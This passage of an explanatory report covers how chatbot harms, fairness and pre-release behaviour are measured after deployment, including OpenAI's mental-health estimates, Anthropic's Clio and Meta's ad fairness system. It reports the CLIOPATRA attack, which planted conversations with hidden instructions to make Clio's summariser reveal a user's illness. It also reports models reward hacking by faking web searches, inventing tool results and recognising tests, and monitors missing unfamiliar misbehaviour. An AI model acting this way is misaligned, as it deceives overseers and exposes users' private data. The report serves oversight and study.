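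OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they could change substantially as its methods improved. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give its graders' sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the estimates for false flags. Grader errors could make the smallest figure, 0.07%, much too high or too low. If it is the uncorrected share of users flagged, and the grader catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, the true share is about 0.03%. If the grader has no false flags but catches only half the cases, the true share is 0.14%.

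The drops in undesired replies are also hard to convert into numbers of people, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. Suppose 10% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning used to get an undesired reply each week. A 65% drop would leave 42,000 people still getting one. If the starting rate was 1%, the same drop would leave 4,200.

On the hard tests, failures fell by 61% for suicide, close to the fall in real conversations. They fell by 89% for mental health, and for emotional reliance the fall was also larger than in real conversations. The choice of test cases probably explains part of the difference. These tests, like the later ones for GPT-5.5, targeted known weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so a low starting score was almost inevitable.

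Goodhart's law is a risk here too, because OpenAI used its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because they rely less on automated grading. They showed smaller improvements, but against a different baseline, so we can't use the difference to estimate how inflated the automated scores are.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

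A resident tells the chatbot that she sees no way out of her debts. Forty messages later, she asks what happens to a claim when the claimant dies. A grader that reads only the last message sees an ordinary question about the rules and misses the possible suicide risk.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe replies in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

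Warning signs can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. With these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, did 39% better at replying safely in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% better in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous in a later, harmless conversation.

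All of these results come from internal tests. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The May announcement has no new figures from traffic, so it doesn't show how often risk builds up this way among real users.

Other researchers use real conversations to study harms that develop slowly. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval from transcripts of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They give a model the earlier part of a conversation and examine how it responds to the next message. This tests the model in situations that someone inventing examples might not think of. But because the transcripts come from people who reported harm, researchers can't use them to estimate how common such conversations are.

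### Learning from conversations without reading them

Checking conversations by hand requires someone to read people's most private messages. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. A resident who knew strangers might read her messages might not mention suicide.

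Anthropic built Clio to study conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). One model summarises a feature of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. The software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a description, again without private details. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see only the clusters that remain.

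An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in Clio's final clusters. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it costs an estimated $49 per 100,000 conversations.

This accuracy is good enough to learn that many people ask for help with code, but far too low to estimate a harm that affects 0.15% of users, because an error rate of 6% is 40 times the prevalence. Clio also removes small clusters to protect privacy, and these may include the rarest harms. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviours and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

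Comparing a grader with a second model can help a team find the grader's mistakes. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers with a second model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was, and looked for clusters where the two disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had missed many translations of sexually explicit text. But Anthropic treated the second model's ratings as the truth, so this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both systems make.

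When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Clio's strongest privacy protections therefore cover research on general use but not the searches most likely to uncover serious harm.

Even the full protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical conversations. They planted messages that resembled a target's conversation, so that Clio would put them in the same cluster, and hid instructions in those messages telling the summarising model to reveal the target's illness. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of conversations, and what they extracted was almost always correct. The attack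 succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

In August 2026 Anthropic opened a pilot that lets outside researchers study its usage data through the same system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that hired attackers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations and then reads the published summaries. Formal privacy guarantees, which mathematically limit how much one person's data can affect the results, would answer this objection better than another audit, but they are hard to apply to Clio's detailed written descriptions.

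### The people who are missing from the sample

Some users never enter the data. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results, and some organisations have agreements that prevent Anthropic from keeping their conversations. Other services let individuals opt out of having their conversations analysed. If a share o of users opts out, the overall prevalence is

π = (1 − o) × π_in + o × π_out,

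where π_in is the prevalence among users who stay in the data and π_out is the prevalence among those who leave. Suppose 20% of the benefits chatbot's users opt out. If 0.15% of the remaining users show signs of suicidal intent but 0.30% of those who opted out do, the true figure is 0.18%. The agency would report 0.15% however many conversations it analysed.

Leaving out users who opted out could make the harm look either rarer or more common than it is. People in distress have good reason to keep their conversations private, but so do lawyers and programmers who use a chatbot only for work. The agency could run a voluntary, anonymous survey of these users, though those who care most about privacy may not answer it. At a minimum, it should publish the share of users it left out.

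### Can outsiders trust figures they cannot check?

Others soon repeated OpenAI's estimates without the qualifications. OpenAI wrote of indicators of "potential" suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent, and Bentley and colleagues (2026) wrote in *JMIR AI* that roughly 1.2 million weekly users indicate a suicide plan or intent. Neither Platformer nor Bentley and colleagues had a way to check OpenAI's figure.

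Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the public's ignorance to deliberate secrecy by technology companies. OpenAI did publish figures that made its product look worrying, and it couldn't release the conversations behind them without violating the privacy of the people who wrote them. But privacy doesn't explain why it left out its graders' error rates or the starting rates of undesired replies. OpenAI also faces a group of mental-health lawsuits in California, which gives it a reason to care how such figures look. Because it expects to keep changing its taxonomies, a lower figure next year might reflect a narrower definition.

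Outsiders can test the product themselves, but their tests don't measure how often harm occurs in real use. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. In August 2026 Transluce reported that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This difference supports OpenAI's claim that newer models respond better, but Transluce designed many of its artificial users as difficult cases, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Transluce also published a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and a template of its legal agreements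 with the companies.

Outside tests can also lead to disputes that only the company's records could settle. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported in October 2026 that parents received no alerts when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, and that most tests may have ended before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

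In a report on teenagers published the same day, OpenAI said that nearly half of them paused or ended their chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. This doesn't show that the reminders worked, because many chats would have ended anyway and there was no comparison with a similar group who got no reminder.

An independent auditor could check OpenAI's prevalence figures without publishing any conversations. Clinicians working under the company's privacy controls would label random samples of flagged and unflagged users, and the auditor would publish the grader's error rates, the corrected prevalence and the share of users missing from the data. The unflagged sample would have to be large, probably tens of thousands of users, and the clinicians would have to read private messages from each of them.

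## How do teams find out whether a deployed system treats groups fairly?

An average over all users can hide a large difference between groups. If a harm affects 0.15% of users overall, it could affect 0.1% of one group that makes up 90% of users and 0.6% of the remaining 10%. To detect such a difference, a team has to choose which measure should be equal across groups, work out who belongs to which group, and collect enough cases from the smallest group.

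Fairness is easiest to define for a system that makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the benefits agency adds a screening model that estimates each household's risk of eviction and flags those at high risk. A caseworker then calls the flagged households to offer help. A household that will be evicted without help is a true case, and the miss rate is the share of true cases that the model doesn't flag.

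### Three definitions that can conflict

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, means that the model flags the same share of every group. Equal error rates means that, in every group, the model misses the same share of true cases and wrongly flags the same share of households that are not true cases. Calibration within groups means that the risk scores match actual rates in each group. For example, about 30% of the households that the model gives a 30% risk should be true cases in every group.

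A model can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. In this example, group A has twice as many true cases as group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 180 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Other households flagged | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Share of all households flagged | 26% | 18% |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 50% |

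The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are not, and a flagged case has a 69% chance of being a true case in group A and a 50% chance in group B. If the agency flagged more of group B to equalise the selection rates, the error rates would no longer be equal. When groups have different shares of true cases, no imperfect model can have both equal error rates and calibrated scores. Even a perfect model would have unequal selection rates, because 20% of group A and 10% of group B are true cases.

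The choice between metrics is therefore a policy choice, as *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* puts it. Here a family can lose its home after a miss, while a false alarm only leads to a phone call, so the agency has good reason to put equal miss rates first.

### How a fair system becomes unfair

A model can pass a fairness test before launch and fail it later even if no one changes it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance that changes by different amounts in different groups. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of property valuations around Chicago, found that drift occurs there because officials hold assessed values fixed between revaluations while prices rise faster in some areas than in others. In the South suburbs, one measure of unequal valuation moved by nearly a fifth within a single revaluation cycle.

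The users can change too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hypothetical lender whose credit model passes its audit at launch. Six months later, the lender serves a different regional mix of applicants. Overall accuracy holds steady, but nobody is measuring the gap in selection rates between groups, which has passed the limit that would have blocked the launch.

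A system's own decisions can also widen a gap. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) simulated teaching software that sets easier work for students it rates as weak. A student rated too low then gets fewer chances to show her real ability. Adding occasional diagnostic questions almost stopped the gap between two groups from widening, and raised the better-placed group's final ability from 0.922 to 0.975. The simulation shows how such feedback can work but doesn't measure how often it happens in real classrooms.

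### Why small groups are hard to monitor

Suppose the screening model misses 10% of true cases in every group at launch. Later its miss rate rises to 16% for a minority that makes up a tenth of the true cases. The overall miss rate becomes

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 16% = 10.6%.

An alarm set at 12% stays silent. The minority's miss rate would have to reach 30% before the overall rate touched the limit.

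The agency therefore needs a separate miss rate for the minority, and how useful it is depends on the number of cases. With n true cases and a miss rate of 10%, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n). With 500 minority cases a month, that is about 1.3 percentage points, so a rise of 6 points is easy to see. With 50 cases, it is about 4.2 points, and a test at the 5% level would detect the same rise in only about one month in four.

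The agency can add up the evidence over several months. A method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps a running score. Each month, the agency adds the number of misses minus a reference value, and the score resets to zero if it would go negative. With 50 cases a month, the agency expects 5 misses normally and 8 after the change, so it could use the midpoint, 6.5, as the reference. If the alarm is set at a score of 6, detecting the change will take four or five months on average. *KAISEN* (2026) applied CUSUM to gaps between groups in clinical models, but described the work as an initial probe and not a validated monitoring tool.

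A team with few cases may fail to detect a gap between groups and wrongly conclude that its system is fair. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns staff in a children's intensive care unit that a patient may deteriorate. The model detected 83% of these events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. Because the difference wasn't statistically significant (P = .07), the study reported that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". But the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate among Black patients ran from 33% to 81%. The data are compatible with almost no gap and with a very large one, so a hospital should keep collecting cases before it calls such a model fair.

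Confidence intervals can be unreliable. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits of whether an update had changed the gap between groups. In one setting, with 1,250 observations per reporting period, intervals that should have contained the true change 95% of the time did so 92% of the time. Intervals calculated in another common way contained it 85% of the time.

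### What retraining did to surgical models

The longest record here comes from US veterans' hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on surgical cases from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1.74 million cases in all. They kept one set of models fixed and used software to adjust the risk estimates of each model in the other set whenever they became less accurate for patients as a whole, which happened two to six times per model.

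The gap in accuracy between men and women widened in all three fixed models. Updating the models brought the gap back to near its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death, and had no clear effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating it improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

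A team should publish each group's figures as well as the gap between them, because the gap can narrow when a model gets worse and widen when it improves. Without updates, the pneumonia model's risk estimates became less accurate for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap in calibration narrowed. Updating the model improved the estimates more for men, who made up 91% of cases, and the gap returned.

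Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested the models on past records, so no patient's care depended on the results. Groups other than Black and white patients were too small to analyse by quarter. A study of models that predict prolonged opioid use, *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, also found that retraining improved overall performance without removing disparities for high-risk groups. A team that retrains a model because of a fairness gap should therefore measure the gap again afterwards.

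### Meta's housing adverts

A court settlement produced one of the most detailed public records of fairness monitoring. In 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that its advertising system discriminated in deciding who saw housing adverts, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the Variance Reduction System (VRS) that Meta agreed to build, which it A/B tested before applying it to all US housing adverts.

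The VRS aims for a form of equal selection rates. It compares each group's share of an advert's impressions (the times the advert appears on someone's screen) with the share expected from the audience the advertiser chose. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

V = ½ Σ |expected share − actual share|.

If men and women should each get 50% of impressions but men get 40% and women 60%, V is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. The system then raises or lowers Meta's bids to show the advert to particular users until the shares are closer together.

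The settlement doesn't require every advert to pass. It sets the share of adverts that must stay within a limit. These are the results for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Limit on V | Required share of adverts | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

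Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, checked these figures with the government's consent. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) recalculated every percentage from totals that Meta supplied and matched Meta's results exactly, which confirms only the arithmetic. Guidehouse also ran Meta's method on artificial data, and Meta found a fault while following up the results. In late 2023, about a tenth of the samples Meta used to work out expected shares had fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse calculated that the effect was too small to change the verdict.

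Outside researchers tested the VRS by buying 36 pairs of identical adverts and labelling one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the VRS on (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). In all 18 tests for race, V was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the VRS result was below 5%. The researchers couldn't see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them from the average results of the adverts with the VRS on, which probably makes the system look slightly better than it is.

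In the same tests, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the VRS on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. A hair product advert that would normally go mostly to Black women reached fewer people in both of the groups compared in four of six tests. This is called levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

V counts impressions rather than people, so an advert that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has a V of zero for sex. The targets also count every advert equally, however many impressions it gets. The 81% target for race lets Meta miss the limit on 19% of adverts, and in a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. Imana and colleagues show that the targets would allow Meta to exempt its biggest advertisers, but not that it did so.

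Meta later extended the VRS to job and credit adverts voluntarily, without publishing targets. Black users made up 43–44% of those shown the hair product advert when it was labelled as housing, 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert, and 60–65% when it had no label. The test used only one advert, shown to three audiences, but the results suggest that the binding targets for housing adverts made a difference. Court oversight of those targets was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

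### Airbnb's bookings and LinkedIn's experiments

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse tracks the booking success rate, the share of US reservation requests that end in a confirmed booking, by the guest's perceived race. Fortune (2022) reported that the first results came from a random sample of 750,000 requests, and that Airbnb judged race from first names and profile photos. Perceived race is suitable for detecting discrimination because a host who discriminates acts on the race they perceive.

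Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports how often guests succeeded in booking a stay, by perceived race. In 2021, the rate was 91.4% for guests perceived to be Black and 94.1% for guests perceived to be white. By 2023, the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. Airbnb had let more guests book without a host's approval and made pending requests more prominent to hosts.

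The improvement looks smaller if we count failures. Black guests' requests failed 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 37% more often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). Both calculations are correct, and a company should publish the rates so that readers can do either. Airbnb attributes only part of the improvement to its changes, and without a control group nobody can say how large that part was. The rates also leave out guests who expected a refusal and never clicked "Reserve".

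LinkedIn, the professional network, looks for unequal effects without knowing anyone's race or sex. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, added a measure of inequality from economics, the Atkinson index, to the company's A/B tests. For users with activity levels x₁ to xₙ, it is

A = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / [mean of x],

where ε (which can't be 1 in this version) expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a site has two users. If each visits five times, A is 0. If one visits once and the other nine times, the average is still five, but A is 0.2. Someone with that ε would give up 20% of all visits to have the rest shared equally.

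Every month, LinkedIn's staff picked out the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and met the teams responsible. They found that changes with no average effect often helped some users and hurt others. LinkedIn eventually cancelled one such change, which promoted a feature without reducing average use of the rest of the site. Fast alerts about new jobs, by contrast, helped poorly connected members most. LinkedIn disguised the published effect sizes, so only their direction is informative.

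The index can reveal a divide that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show who is at the top and who is at the bottom. A is the same whether men make nine visits each and women one, or the reverse, so a company that wants to detect sex discrimination still needs to know its users' sex.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last three months of 2023 because they needed time to see what happened to the patients. The benefits agency would have to wait longer, since an eviction may take a year. It should follow every household for the same length of time before counting that household, or recent months will seem to have fewer misses than they do.

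Outcomes that never arrive are more dangerous if they are missing more often in one group. Suppose the model misses 16 of 100 true cases in the minority and 10 of 100 in the majority. The agency knows about the households it called, but it learns of a missed one only if the family later asks for help. If half of the missed minority families and 80% of the missed majority families do so, the agency sees 8 misses in each group. The apparent miss rates are then 8.7% (8 of 92) and 8.2% (8 of 98), so the gap shrinks from 6 points to about half a point.

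To correct this, the agency could contact a random 1 in 20 of the households that the model didn't flag and count each missed case it finds as 20. It would need to sample small groups more heavily. For flagged households, a helpful phone call may prevent the eviction and make a correct flag look like a false alarm. The caseworker can record what she finds during the call, such as an eviction notice, so the agency doesn't have to rely on the final outcome.

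### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

The veterans' hospitals had patients' own statements of their race and sex. Many organisations don't, and Meta estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, as Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, explains. The method combines census statistics on surnames and places:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

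Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in 10,000 white Americans live in a certain area. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so a person with that surname in that area has a 0.6 in 2.2, or 27%, chance of being Black.

Meta assigns a race when the probability reaches 50%. If 1,000 people share these details, Meta would count all of them as white, although about 270 are Black. Guidehouse accepted this cutoff as standard practice but found that the results were sensitive to it. Meta also leaves out some impressions, such as those where the user's area is unknown or has too few people for a good estimate.

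Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true miss rate is 16% for the minority and 10% for the majority. If a fifth of the people labelled as minority belong to the majority, the minority's measured miss rate would be 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 10% = 14.8%. Wrong labels can also make the gap look larger, because people whose surname and address suggest the wrong race may differ from the rest of their group. The agency could check its estimates by asking a random sample of residents for their race, as long as answering is voluntary and caseworkers never see the replies.

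### Fairness in a chatbot that decides nothing

The three definitions have rough equivalents for the benefits chatbot, even though it doesn't approve or reject anyone. Selection rates become the share of each group that the chatbot refers to a human adviser or refuses to answer. Error rates become the share of answers that are wrong, including those that wrongly discourage a claim. Calibration applies to the certainty its answers express, so "you probably qualify" should be right equally often in every language.

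The agency can test these with paired questions, asking the same 1,000 eligibility questions in the majority language and in a minority language. Suppose the chatbot gets 20 questions wrong only in the majority language and 50 wrong only in the minority language. The difference is 30 and its standard error is about √(20 + 50) = 8.4, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same design works for dialects, or for names that suggest a particular ethnicity. But translated questions are tidier than the ones people write themselves, so the agency also has to check a sample of real conversations from each group.

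The grader that reads those conversations may be less accurate in some languages. If it catches 80% of wrong answers in the majority language and 50% in the minority language, true error rates of 2% and 3.2% would both appear as 1.6%. The agency therefore needs expert labels in each language it compares.

Even a chatbot that answers everyone equally well can leave one group worse off. Residents who can't read easily may give up before asking anything, and correct advice doesn't help much if someone can't complete the claim form. For each group, the agency could compare the share of eligible people who receive their payments before and after launch, ideally while some areas still use the old help pages.

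## Can a team forecast how a new model will behave after release?

Canary releases, graders and fairness checks can measure a new version only once people are using it. If the benefits agency could forecast how often a new model would wrongly discourage residents, it could fix the model before anyone lost money. OpenAI makes such forecasts for ChatGPT by replaying old conversations through the new model, which is how it estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy. The method has predicted some large changes well. But in the one launch for which OpenAI registered its forecasts before seeing the results, they were no more accurate on average than assuming nothing would change.

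### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next answer.
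3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of behaviours to count.
4. Fix the grader's instructions, have it label every new answer, and use the share of bad answers as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose the agency replays 100,000 conversations and the grader finds 40 answers that wrongly discourage a claim. If the real rate after launch is 60 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. A forecast of 90 would have been too high by the same factor.

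As in a shadow run, no resident sees the new answers, but the agency can replay the same conversations through any number of candidate models. Replaying them also gives the agency a prediction it can check against real traffic, unlike a score on a hard test.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spread over four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI left out business customers and any conversation with a file attached. The grader looked for 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of forbidden content and 9 kinds of misconduct, such as inventing facts. OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but it registered those for GPT-5.4 on a public research site before looking at the results. Here are six of them, as rates per 100,000 answers:

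| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts across the launches had a median error of a factor of 1.5, and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. The worst error in the GPT-5.4 study was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating with the browser tool, which the forecast underestimated by a factor of 21.

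A team using these forecasts would have had clear warning that the problem with tool results was about to triple, but would have felt reassured about emotional reliance just before its rate rose two and a half times. All five GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. On this evidence, a team has good reason to delay a launch and investigate when a forecast shows a large rise, and to keep checking for problems even when the forecast is low.

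### Thirteen cases and a simpler rival

When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's hard tests. The cases were drawn from nine kinds of forbidden content and three launches.

The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases. Three of those were about extremism, where the hard tests found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard tests in 7. Extremist answers were also so rare that chance could easily have produced some of the changes. GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 is about four answers in a sample of 200,000. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard tests in 16.

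A team also can't know before launch which behaviours will change by a factor of 1.5, so it needs forecasts that are good across the whole list. The obvious rival is to assume that the old model's rates will persist, which costs nothing. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the real rate q with

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

where a lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, and the test gave no support for the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). It won on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

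The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because the formula gives them more weight. The simulation did badly on invented facts, forecasting 127 per 100,000 when the real rate was 322. It would have beaten the old rates on average if that behaviour were excluded, but lost by much more if tool results, which it forecast well, were excluded. One launch and 20 behaviours are too few to settle which method is better.

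OpenAI registered only its first forecasts before the release, on 6 March 2026. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts did not beat the hard tests at the 5% level (p = 0.13), but the April forecasts did (p = 0.006). The April p-value rose to 0.047 when the team corrected a mistake that had made the hard tests look worse than they were. OpenAI published all three analyses, which lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the version. Few companies make this possible for their safety claims.

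### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Write r(X→Y) for the rate when model X answers conversations taken from model Y, and r(X) for X's real rate. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

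The first bracket measures the effect of changed messages, and the second measures the fidelity of the replay. Suppose the real rate is 60, the replay of the new model's own conversations gives 30, and the replay of the old ones gives 45. The changed messages multiply the rate by 1.5 and the poor replay halves it, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of only 1.33. A fairly accurate forecast can therefore contain two large errors that partly cancel.

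Inaccurate replays caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. OpenAI had generated the replayed answers with different software from the live product's, and has since changed this. The benefits agency could make a similar mistake by replaying March's questions against April's rulebook. Removing identifying details may also distort the results. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suspected that this step made its grader flag invented facts where there were none.

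If a replay is wrong by the same factor for both models, a team can correct for it. In the simulation, the harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both well below the real rates. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer than 36.5 to its eventual rate of 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content less accurate, so teams still need a faithful replay.

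Changes in the messages mattered less, though the study tested only one fairly small change of model and measured real use between 7 and 21 days after launch. Recent conversations are probably the best to replay. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept editing the system prompt.

### Finding a behaviour nobody was looking for

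Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a kind of reward hacking, where a model learns a shortcut that scores well in training without doing the intended task. OpenAI later ran its automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 launch and found the behaviour, so the search could have caught it before release.

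This evidence is encouraging but limited, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because it rests on one relatively common behaviour. The same search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, but that result covers only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 answers. It also assumes that the search never misses anything that appears ten times.

OpenAI tested a similar assumption on the monitor it uses for its staff's coding tasks. It deleted each known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still detected it. The monitor rated serious cases at least 2 out of 4 for severity about 95% of the time, but rated them 3 or 4 less than half the time. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many serious failures of an unfamiliar kind.

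### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites findings that leading models can reliably distinguish tests from real use and sometimes behave differently as a result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes testing by Apollo Research, an outside group. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in an early version of the model, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results provided little evidence.

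Replayed conversations mostly avoid this problem, because real people wrote the messages. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests. It identified the conventional tests from exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py". Despite the similar rates for real and replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 might still be able to tell them apart if it saw them side by side.

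### Coding agents with imitation tools

OpenAI did run a side-by-side test for coding agents, whose sessions are much harder to replay. An agent may read files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' responses.

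That model needs a lot of help to produce realistic simulations. OpenAI gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge, GPT-5.4, then compared a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still be able to tell them apart.

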